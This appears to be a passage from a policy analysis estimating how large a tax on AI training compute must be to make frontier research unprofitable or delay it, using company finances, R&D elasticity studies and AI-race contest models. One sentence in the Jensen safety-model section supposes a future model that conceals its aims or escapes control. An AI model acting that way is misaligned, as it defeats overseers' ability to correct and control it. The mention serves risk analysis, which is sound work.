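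These companies could pay a training tax. Alphabet made $26 billion of net income in the same quarter in which it burned $9 billion of cash, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Their spending is limited by what shareholders will tolerate, which can change within weeks. A tax that would not affect their spending in a boom might cause large cuts when investors are nervous.

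### How much do developers expect to earn?

No developer publishes the value it expects from a training run. The closest public account for a single model is *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which examines whether GPT-5 earned back its development cost. Because OpenAI's accounts do not separate its models, the paper counts everything the company sold between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion and the compute to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release.

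Even if we ignore the other running costs, V is then 0.4 times C. With a taxed share of 0.6, the break-even rate is minus 100%, so OpenAI would have needed a subsidy equal to its entire research compute bill. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

OpenAI still went on to train larger models, which suggests that this calculation omits some of what it gained. Sevilla and colleagues give two reasons why an unprofitable model can be worth training. It demonstrates progress, which attracts customers and investors, and much of the research behind it carries over to its successors. They acknowledge that research can't be cleanly divided between models. The V that matters for a tax includes these later benefits, so we can infer little about a developer's break-even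 rate from its losses on one model.

Anthropic's more recent figures are much better. In the first half of 2026, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers by about $13.9 billion. In 2025, it spent about $7 billion on everything except inference, including $4.1 billion on research compute. If we treat the $7 billion as the cost of the models that earned the $13.9 billion, the break-even rate for a tax on research compute is about 170%. Including selling costs, such as large fees to cloud companies, would lower the rate, while including anything the models earned after June would raise it.

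To look further ahead, we can use a company's market value, which is roughly what investors think its future profits are worth after all costs and income tax. Dividing it by the future cost of the compute that a legislature would tax gives the constant tax rate that would use up all of those profits. The Tribune puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, half of it due before December 2030. If two-thirds goes to research, the taxed compute would cost about $300 billion by then and $600 billion in total.

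| Market value of Anthropic | Taxed compute of $300 billion | Taxed compute of $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 trillion | 367% | 183% |
| $1.5 trillion | 500% | 250% |
| $1.8 trillion | 600% | 300% |

These illustrative rates are for a non-deductible tax, because shareholders value profit after income tax. They are probably too high, for two reasons. Anthropic will need more compute than it has committed to buy, including $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips that the Hindustan Times says are not in the total. It would also keep part of its value if it stopped research, because it would still have its cash and the models it has already trained. However, the calculation does not discount future compute bills, which makes the rates somewhat too low.

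The market values are very uncertain. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Prospective buyers had valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, and some at as little as $1.1 trillion in November, according to *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026). On the first day of trading, its value briefly passed $2 trillion and closed at $1.8 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. The break-even rates in the table would have moved by the same proportions in those seven weeks.

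Investors are also assuming that profit margins will rise substantially. Before the listing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* estimated that Anthropic's margins would have to rise from 44% to 70% to justify the price then under discussion. Competition may prevent that. Nolan notes that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

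For OpenAI, even current revenue is unclear. The Business Times' *OpenAI's third-quarter revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on one anonymous source for the quarterly figure, and the company declined to comment. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. A legislature that set a rate using such figures would be relying on companies that will benefit if it gets the rate wrong.

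The evidence supports only a broad conclusion. At late-2026 valuations, a tax on research compute would probably have to reach hundreds of percent to make frontier research unprofitable for Anthropic as a whole. A 50% tax might still stop individual runs that are barely profitable or that use chips that could otherwise serve customers. If investors lost confidence in AI profits, the break-even rate could fall by half even if the tax and the technology stayed the same.

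### What executives say about spending

Technology executives often say they would rather spend too much on AI than too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. If they mean it, their companies will buy more compute than expected demand justifies. To change their decisions, a tax would have to outweigh this extra willingness to spend as well as the expected profit.

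Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the opposite danger in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a developer has to order compute well before it knows its revenue. If it buys enough for its most optimistic forecast and the growth arrives a year late, it can go bankrupt. The three executives could agree about how valuable AI will be and still worry about different dangers, because Alphabet and Meta can pay for a mistake out of advertising revenue and Anthropic cannot. Their statements are therefore consistent with Alphabet and Meta being limited by their break-even rates and Anthropic by its funds.

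None of these statements gives a value for V or shows what the company would do if training compute cost twice as much. They also come from people who need investors to accept their spending plans. Pichai's reasoning would apply less well to a taxed training run. He argued that Alphabet could use spare data centres for other things, but it could not recover the tax it had paid on a failed run.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as making a stronger claim, that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. If Anthropic believes this, it would lose most of its future business by cancelling its research, and V is far larger than the sales of any one model. But a prospectus is also a sales document, and the claim helps justify hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments.

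Companies' responses to higher compute prices are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic has bought expensive short-term compute, which shows that it will pay a premium, but it did so to serve customers whose payments could cover the higher price immediately. It might not have paid the same premium for a training run that would earn nothing until the following year.

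## How much delay does a given rate buy?

Below the break-even rate, a developer still trains, but it may train a smaller model or wait for cheaper chips. Either way, the largest training runs reach a given size later than they would without the tax. If a tax halves the compute that developers use, the delay equals the time frontier compute takes to double.

### The delay formula

Suppose that the price elasticity of compute, ε, is the same at every price. A tax that raises the developer's price by τ then multiplies the compute it buys by (1 + τ)^(−ε). If frontier training compute would otherwise grow at a steady rate g, the delay in years is:

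delay = ε × ln(1 + τ) ÷ g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, finds that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which makes g about 1.61. Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, the largest known to Epoch AI. If ε is 1, a 100% tax halves the run to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the frontier reaches the planned size about five months late.

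| Tax rate | Delay if ε = 0.5 | Delay if ε = 1 | Delay if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 100% | 2.6 months | 5.2 months | 10.3 months |
| 200% | 4.1 months | 8.2 months | 16.4 months |
| 400% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| **Rate for a one-year delay** | **2,400%** | **400%** | **124%** |

A 10% tax causes a delay of three weeks, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that small taxes gain very little time. The table assumes that suppliers pass the full tax on to developers. If suppliers absorb a quarter of it, a 100% rate raises the developer's price by only 75%, and the delay at ε = 1 falls from 5.2 months to 4.2. For a graduated tax, the relevant rate is the one charged on the last operation.

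With an elasticity of one, the developer spends the same total on compute with or without the tax, so every dollar of tax is a dollar less for chips. A developer that has already raised all the money it can is in roughly this position. The rate needed for a one-year delay is then the yearly growth factor minus one. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth factor is four to six, so the rate is between 300% and 500%.

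A given tax rate causes a longer delay if compute growth slows. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and developers will probably reach the economic limit on their length around 2027. Without the 1.4-fold yearly increase in length, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also expects the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute to become so large within a few years that their compute cannot grow much faster than chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that pace and ε = 1, a 100% tax would cause a nine-month delay, and a one-year delay would require a 150% tax.

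### Why a constant rate delays only once

A constant tax reduces compute by the same proportion every year. If a developer would have used 5, 25 and 125 units of compute in successive years, a 100% tax with ε = 1 reduces this to 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5. Compute still grows fivefold a year, and the developer stays about five months behind its old schedule for as long as the tax lasts.

To slow growth in compute, the legislature would have to keep raising the tax rate. At half the current growth rate, compute would grow by a factor of 2.24 a year (the square root of five) instead of five. The table shows the tax rate this requires at the end of each year.

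| Elasticity | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 400% | 2,400% | 12,400% |
| ε = 1 | 124% | 400% | 1,018% |
| ε = 2 | 50% | 124% | 234% |

These rates come from the same formula. After two years at half the normal growth rate, developers are one year behind, and with ε = 1 a one-year delay requires a 400% tax, whether the legislature imposes it at once or gradually. Raising it gradually lets the legislature start low, but the rate soon reaches the hundreds of percent at which frontier research might stop being profitable for Anthropic. A policy meant to slow training could therefore end it at some companies. Developers that expect the rate to rise also have a reason to train sooner.

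### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. If rental prices follow this trend, a developer paying a constant 10% tax returns to its original price per operation in about three months. This takes a year for a 50% tax, 1.7 years for a 100% tax, and four years for a 400% tax.

These periods are longer than the delays in the first table because developers' budgets grow too. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so a developer can buy its old quantity of compute again well before the taxed price falls back to its old level.

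The improvement also comes in bursts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If a legislature introduced a 100% tax just before such a change, the new chips could cancel the price increase almost at once.

A charge fixed in dollars per FLOP remains more effective as chips improve. The illustrative charge of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP starts at 45% of the price of compute. If that price falls in line with the chip trend, the charge reaches 67% of it after one year and 149% after three. Eventually the charge makes up most of what the developer pays, so better chips hardly lower the total. With ε = 1, compute growth would then slow from fivefold to about 3.4-fold a year. A fixed charge can't slow growth further, because it offsets only the growth that comes from cheaper chips, not the growth that comes from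 larger budgets.

### How research spending responds to its cost

The delay is proportional to ε, and there is no good direct estimate of ε for frontier training. The nearest evidence concerns tax credits for research and development (R&D), which many governments use to lower the cost of company research. To apply it to compute, we need a standard formula from the economics of production:

ε = s × (elasticity of research) + (1 − s) × σ

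Here, s is compute's share of research costs. The elasticity of research is the percentage by which a company cuts its total research when research becomes one percent more expensive. σ measures how easily the company can replace compute with other inputs, such as researchers. The formula is exact only for small price changes.

In theory, the elasticity of research is fairly high. Suppose a model's value rises with the size of the project to the power *a*, and the developer keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar of value. The elasticity is then 1 ÷ (1 − *a*), which is always more than one. For the illustrative developer, halving the run lowers the model's value from $6 billion to $4.5 billion, so *a* is about 0.42 and the elasticity is about 1.7. If compute is 60% of costs and nothing can replace it, ε is about 1.

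The evidence from actual companies is mixed. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen compare nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997 in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2000). They calculate how taxes and credits changed the cost of research in each country every year, then relate those changes to R&D spending, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide shocks. They find that a 10% fall in cost raises R&D by about 1% in the short run and by just under 10% in the long run. The long-run elasticity of about one is in line with the American studies they cite, which found values of at least one.

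This slow response matters for a tax on AI because frontier compute is growing so quickly. If companies make a tenth of their full response in the first year and a tenth of what remains in each later year, they will take six to seven years to make half of it. At its current pace, frontier compute would grow more than ten-thousandfold in that time.

*How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) uses more recent company records, from 19 countries between 2000 and 2021, and separates different kinds of company. The records are grouped by country, industry and company size. It finds an overall elasticity of about 0.5. The elasticity is above 1.5 for small and medium-sized companies that do relatively little research, but lower by 1.1 for large companies and by 0.8 for research-intensive ones. For companies that are both large and research-intensive, as every frontier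 developer is, it is essentially zero.

One proposed explanation is that small companies have more trouble borrowing, so a tax credit pays for projects they could not otherwise afford. Young companies also respond especially strongly. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in being large, research-intensive and young, and OpenAI in particular still depends on investors. OpenAI's response may therefore be well above zero, while Alphabet's may be close to zero.

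### Research that moves elsewhere

Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* finds a much larger response, but one that would be of little use to a government worried about catastrophe. It studies American states between 1981 and 2004, when many of them introduced or increased their own R&D credits. In the long run, a 1% rise in the cost of research within a state lowers research in that state by about 2.5%, and a 1% rise in the cost in other states raises it by about the same amount. When costs rise everywhere, the two effects cancel and total research hardly changes.

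A country that taxed only the compute within its borders could find the same thing. With an elasticity of 2.5, a 100% tax would reduce domestic training compute by more than 80%, which would look like a dramatic success to officials even if all the lost training had moved abroad. Moving between countries is harder than moving between states, but Bloom and colleagues also find some evidence that companies shift research across national borders in response to tax. Taxing a developer's training compute wherever it trains would remove part of the incentive to move.

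The table converts these estimates into delays. It assumes that compute is 60% of research costs and, for illustration, that σ is 0.5.

| Evidence | Elasticity of research | Implied ε | Delay from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appelt and colleagues, large research-intensive companies | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 months |
| Bloom and colleagues, short run | 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.3 months |
| Appelt and colleagues, all companies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 months |
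| Bloom and colleagues, long run | 1 | 0.8 | 4.1 months |
| Wilson, within one state | 2.5 | 1.7 | 8.8 months, mostly from moving |

### Why compute may respond differently

The price changes in these studies are much smaller than those a deterrent tax would cause. The federal credit in Wilson's data is worth about 13% of eligible spending at the margin, and the average state credit had reached about half that by 2006. No one has observed how a large company responds when a major research cost doubles, let alone when it rises fivefold. The elasticity could be much higher at such rates, because a company that ignores a 5% increase may have to reconsider its whole plan after a 200% increase.

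The R&D studies also cover a different kind of spending from compute. Bloom and colleagues treat 90% of R&D as current expenditure, with equipment and buildings making up the rest. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) argue in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that developers can adjust to a change in the price of compute more easily than to one in researchers' wages, because companies can accumulate physical capital faster than staff. That would make the response to a compute tax quicker than the R&D studies suggest. However, developers book most of their compute more than a year ahead, so their first-year response could still be very small.

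Credits also differ from taxes because companies can choose not to claim them. Appelt and colleagues find that in an average country and industry, fewer than half of the companies doing research receive the relief, and that accounting for this raises their estimated elasticities by about 60%. A tax would apply to everyone, so studies that assume every company claims its credit may understate the response to a tax. Relabelling has the opposite effect on estimates, because companies may call ordinary expenses research to get a credit, which makes the credit look more effective than it is. Under a training tax, they would try to label training as something else, and taxed compute would fall by more than actual training.

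### What recent price rises show

The rental market has provided a rough test of higher prices. GMT8 Press reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose nearly 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that its index relies on surveys of cloud companies and compute buyers, checked against actual transactions. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites Chinese industry sources for a smaller increase. Prices were still rising in the autumn. Spheron (2026), which rents out chips itself, lists an increase from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour at the cloud company Nebius on 1 October.

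The rents show that better chips do not always make compute cheaper to rent. While the shortage lasts, developers cannot count on falling prices to offset a tax.

We can learn much less about ε from the rents, because they rose when buyers wanted more compute, and purchases rose with them. To measure the elasticity, we would need a price rise with some other cause. We can say only that an increase of nearly 40% did not visibly interrupt frontier training. That is a weak finding, because even with ε = 1 the increase would have caused a delay of only about 2.4 months, easy to miss in an irregular series of model releases. A legislature would also learn very little by trying a 10% tax first, because the expected 9% reduction in compute would be far too small to detect against fivefold yearly growth.

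Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide a better estimate for finished models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, they put the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models just above one, though they call the estimate preliminary. This elasticity affects who pays a tax on training, although it is not an estimate of ε for training itself. If customers are more sensitive to price than research departments are, a small price cut is enough to make them take up the chips that research gives up. Suppose research uses a quarter of all AI chips and has an elasticity of 0.5, while customers have an elasticity of 1.1. The developer then pays about 87% of the tax, compared with 75% when both are equally sensitive.

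The most reasonable guess for the leading developers seems to be an ε of 0.2 to 0.5 in the first year or two, rising to between 0.5 and 1. At those values, a 100% tax would cause a delay of one to three months at first and three to five months later.

### From less compute to later capabilities

A government cares about when dangerous capabilities arrive, which depends on algorithms as well as compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the tax left that progress untouched, it would delay capabilities by less than it delays compute. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a tax on experiments should slow algorithmic progress too.

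Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model both effects. They measure capability by the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of software task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with 50% reliability. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that efficiency improves at a pace set by the compute used for experiments. New ideas may get harder to find, so steady progress requires growing amounts of compute. Over time:

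growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth of research compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent, which they estimate at 0.454. k is the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes with each unit of growth in experimental compute. Since γ and k are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If the number of researchers keeps growing regardless, the reduction is about 45% instead of 50%.

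A constant tax would have a smaller effect. Suppose a 100% tax halves research compute, which would otherwise grow fivefold a year. Compute would then reach any given level 5.2 months late. In the version of the model that includes researchers, the time horizon is at first 27% shorter than it would have been without the tax, a delay of about 3.4 months. The delay grows to about 4.5 months as having fewer experiments slows algorithmic progress.

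*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a different model, in which the delay builds up over time. It assumes that compute quadruples every year and that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A 300% tax with ε = 1 would cut compute to a quarter, putting it a year behind. But a capability that was one year away would arrive only about seven months late, and one that was three years away about eleven months late. A tax introduced shortly before a dangerous capability arrives therefore delays it by much less than the delay formula suggests.

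Slower compute growth causes far longer delays if it lasts. Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. With 80% reliability, they arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. A tax could have a similar effect only if its rate kept rising.

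The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues test one part of it, and they do not regard the test as decisive. They use two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but were built with nearly the same methods. A single value of γ fits the 30 data points well. The gains seem to level off slightly for the largest models, and if that pattern is real, a slowdown would cause even longer delays.

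Their model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at an accelerating pace without needing more compute. If that happened, a compute tax would lose most of its effect when it mattered most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some reassurance, finding that many efficiency improvements bring large gains only at large scales of compute. Limits on compute, including regulatory ones, could therefore substantially slow algorithmic progress.

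Algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is another reason to tax all research compute. Even if a tax on final runs alone halved the compute they use, the delay in the Whitfill model would stay at about 3.4 months, because experiments would continue as before.

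## How does a race between developers change the rate?

The break-even and delay formulas assume that each developer's rivals have fixed plans. In a race, a model's value depends on how it compares with competing models. A developer falls behind if it cuts back alone, but not if a tax makes its rivals cut back too. A race therefore makes it easier for a tax to shrink training runs but much harder for it to stop them.

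### The simplest contest

Suppose that N equal developers compete for a prize worth V, such as leadership of the AI market, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute they buy. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If a unit of compute costs p, including tax, a developer that buys x units out of a total of X expects to earn:

V × (x ÷ X) − p × x

One more unit raises its chance of winning by (X − x) ÷ X². The developer keeps buying until that gain, multiplied by V, equals p. Since the developers are equal, X is N times x, which gives:

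compute per developer = V(N − 1) ÷ (N²p)

Multiplying by p cancels the price and gives each developer's spending, V(N − 1) ÷ N². Each developer expects to win V ÷ N, so its expected profit is V ÷ N², whatever the tax.

With three developers and a prize of $90 billion, each spends $20 billion on compute for a one-in-three chance of winning. That chance is worth $30 billion, so each expects a profit of $10 billion. A 100% tax doubles the price of compute, so each developer buys half as much and still spends $20 billion, of which $10 billion goes to the government. Its chance of winning is still one in three, so it still expects to make $10 billion.

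In this model, a uniform tax slows the race, but no uniform rate ends it. Under a 50% tax, all three developers cut their compute by a third, so none of them falls behind the others and their profits don't change. Their profits would be unchanged even under a 900% tax, which would reduce everyone's compute to a tenth. The break-even formula would instead imply that a 50% tax stops the run, because the $10 billion profit is half of the $20 billion compute bill. That would be correct if all three developers kept buying the same amount of compute. The price elasticity of compute is exactly one, so a 100% tax again delays the frontier by about five months.

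How much compute developers buy depends as much on the value of the prize as on the price of compute. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) points out that in the classic version of this contest, contestants spend the same share of the prize whatever its size. If developers double their estimate of the prize, they spend twice as much, and a 100% tax no longer reduces their compute. If their estimates rose in the same proportion as Anthropic's valuation around its share offering, from as little as $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, that would cancel a tax of about 64%.

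Doubling a developer's compute may not double its odds of winning. If the odds rise only with the square root of compute, the formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) implies that contestants spend half as much of the prize as they would if the odds rose in proportion to compute. Each of the three developers would spend $10 billion and expect a profit of $20 billion. Doubling the price of compute would still halve the amount they use. Their compute would fall by less if each additional unit costs more than the last, for example because demand for chips exceeds supply. In *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025), effort varies with the square root of the ratio of prize to cost, so doubling the cost reduces effort by only 29%.

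### Fixed costs and dropping out

A tax can drive developers out of the race if they have to buy some compute just to take part. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the three developers must spend $2 billion on staff and buy $4 billion of basic compute, neither of which improves its chance of winning. The tax applies to all compute, including the basic compute.

| Tax rate | Developers left | Total compute, at pre-tax prices | Profit of each remaining developer |
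|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | $72 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | 3 | $52 billion | $2 billion |
| 150% | 2 | $26 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 400% | 2 | $17 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 450% | 1 | $4 billion | $66 billion |

At a rate of 100%, all three developers just break even, and any higher rate drives one of them out. The other two then have a much better chance of winning, and at 150% they earn more than twice what they earned without the tax. A leading developer might therefore welcome a tax if it expects a weaker rival to drop out. A second developer leaves only when the rate exceeds about 413%. The last developer has nobody to outspend, so it buys only its basic compute, although in reality it would still gain something from a better model.

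These rates depend on how much of the fixed cost is taxable. If the whole $6 billion went on staff, no tax on compute would drive anyone out. The rates also depend on the order in which developers commit their money. *Success functions in large contests* and the simple contest assume that everyone chooses at once, while *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when contestants move in turn, a small number of them can spend almost the entire prize. That leaves much less profit to cover fixed costs, so a lower tax would push someone out. AI developers announce large chip orders and release models in response to one another, so they probably fall between these two cases.

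### Could a tax make the race less safe?

Developers can respond to expensive compute by spending less on safety. Jensen and colleagues study this with a contest in which each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Leaving out constants, their two production formulas are:

performance = (performance compute)^β

safety = (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

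Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 4 is four-to-one odds, or an 80% chance. α is the percentage by which safety rises when safety compute increases by one percent, and β is the equivalent for performance and performance compute. Safety falls by θ percent when performance rises by one percent, because better models are harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If a disaster happens, no one gets the prize and every developer suffers a further loss.

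The equations have no convenient solution, so Jensen and colleagues solve them by computer. The program starts with a guess at each developer's spending, calculates every developer's best response to the others, and repeats this until no developer wants to change its spending. They check each claim at a finite set of parameter values. They call the results robust observations about the model and do not present them as proofs.

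For identical developers, they find that a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, if a tax halves both safety compute and performance compute, the loss of safety compute lowers safety by a factor of 2^α. Lower performance raises safety by a factor of 2^(θβ), because weaker models are easier to make safe. Safety therefore rises overall only if θβ is greater than α.

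The main illustration sets both α and β to 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, halving all compute raises a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to about 83%. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 77%. A tax therefore makes disaster more likely if safety depends heavily on compute and better models are not much harder to control. In this example, though, doubling the price changes the odds only slightly either way.

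Nobody has measured θ for the models that a training tax is meant to prevent. Jensen and colleagues mention evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, which would favour cheap compute. But that evidence is about chatbots from 2022, and a model that can conceal its aims or escape control could be much harder to make safe. Their analysis also treats the contest as happening at a single moment, so it doesn't count the extra time a tax would give people outside the companies to prepare. A tax that fails their test could therefore still be worthwhile.

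Exempting safety compute would avoid the problem in theory, but developers would then have a reason to label capability research as safety research. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that taxes or subsidies that depend on what developers do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would be better.

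The model also gives a reason to avoid taxing competitors unequally. A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster almost impossible, because the others can't compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. A modest advantage can make things worse, since the developers that fall slightly behind may neglect safety to catch up. A percentage tax that valued a company's own chips at the cost of making them would give that company such an advantage.

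*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling a contest in which developers divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each developer fewer resources always delays artificial general intelligence, but whether it also lowers the risk of disaster depends on the number of developers. When there are few, each expects to gain from success and would spend part of any extra resources on safety, so taking resources away can raise the risk. Above a critical number, developers race even though they expect success to be harmful on average, and giving them fewer resources lowers the risk.

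Developers keep racing because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. "So, they may as well participate," Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds*. A tax set at the break-even rate would be too low to change such a developer's decision, because its alternative to racing is also bad.

### Racing against a common rule

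None of these contests measures how much competition speeds developers up. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each of three developers chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all three lose what they stood to own. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and finishing a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

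In Gan's main scenario, the three racing developers put half their compute into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, a share of 0.06% would maximise their combined expected value. They would then finish in 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

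Gan explains the difference with what he calls a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25% a month, the rate at which developers discount future income. For a racing developer it is 8.3%, made up of:

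- 0.25% for discounting
- 0.5% because the developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates
- 7.5% for the better odds of winning that come with finishing earlier.

Research compute has a weak effect on the finishing date. Halving it moves the date from 18 months to 22.1, partly because a slower developer reaches the later stages with more chips. With an elasticity of one, a 100% tax would therefore delay the finish by about four months. A one-year delay requires reducing research to 7.7% of compute, which would take a tax of about 550%. Reducing it to 0.06% would take a tax of roughly 80,000%.

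### A charge for finishing early

Gan's paper does not set a tax, but its hurdles imply one. For a racing developer, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% of its stake: 0.25% from receiving income sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning. The stake is everything it stands to own if there is no catastrophe, including its chance at the prize. At the common rule's pace, finishing a month earlier would add 0.25% to the hazard, of which the developer counts a third, or about 0.08%. To make it content with that pace, a charge has to cover the difference:

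charge per month gained = (racing hurdle − discount rate) ÷ N

With Gan's numbers, this is (8.3% − 0.25%) ÷ 3, or about 2.7% of the developer's stake for each month sooner that it finishes. On a stake of $1 trillion, that is $27 billion a month. For a developer worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offering price, it would be about $40 billion. The percentage hardly depends on the number of competitors, since it is 2.4% with two developers and 2.6% with four.

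Smaller charges also slow the race. With three developers, a charge lowers the racing hurdle by three times the amount of the charge, and Gan reports how much research developers do at several lower hurdles. The table combines the two to show how much research developers do under each charge. The charges are calculated from his results and do not appear in his paper.

| Charge per month gained, share of stake | On a stake of $1 trillion | Research share of compute | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
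|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 1.25% | $12.5 billion | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 1.8% | $18 billion | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 2.5% | $25 billion | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.7% | $27 billion | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Charging less than half of the full amount would delay the finish by almost a year. Safety requirements seem less effective. In Gan's model, making every developer spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 54%, because the developers also race faster.

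A tax authority can't observe how many months a developer has gained, so it would have to base the charge on something it can measure. It could set a fee for the first models to reach a specified capability and lower the fee every month, or it could tax research compute. Suppose a developer's compute for the whole period costs $100 billion, so 1% of it costs $1 billion. If 25% of that compute goes to research, moving another 1% of the total into research brings the finish forward by about a quarter of a month. At $5 billion per month gained, the charge is about $1.2 billion, a tax rate of about 120%. If the stake were $500 billion, the rate would be 60%.

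No single tax rate on compute would reproduce the whole table. At a research share of 8%, the same amount of compute saves almost a month, so the $12.5 billion charge equals a tax of about 1,100%. The rate would be lower if the longer period also raised the compute bill, but it would probably still have to rise as developers did less research. Under a graduated tax, the rate falls instead.

The charge depends heavily on the numbers in Gan's scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not treat either as an estimate. He also calculates a case in which the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The racing hurdle is then 1.7%, and the charge falls to about 0.5% of the stake per month, or $5 billion a month on a $1 trillion stake.

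The required tax rate falls when the danger is smaller because of how Gan measures the strength of the race. He assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research, then sets the importance of finishing early to match. If the danger is smaller, a weaker race explains the same behaviour, and a lower tax rate offsets it. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of race explains a 50% research share. If the race stays as strong as in the main scenario, developers facing a nine- or twelve-month period put all the compute they can into research.

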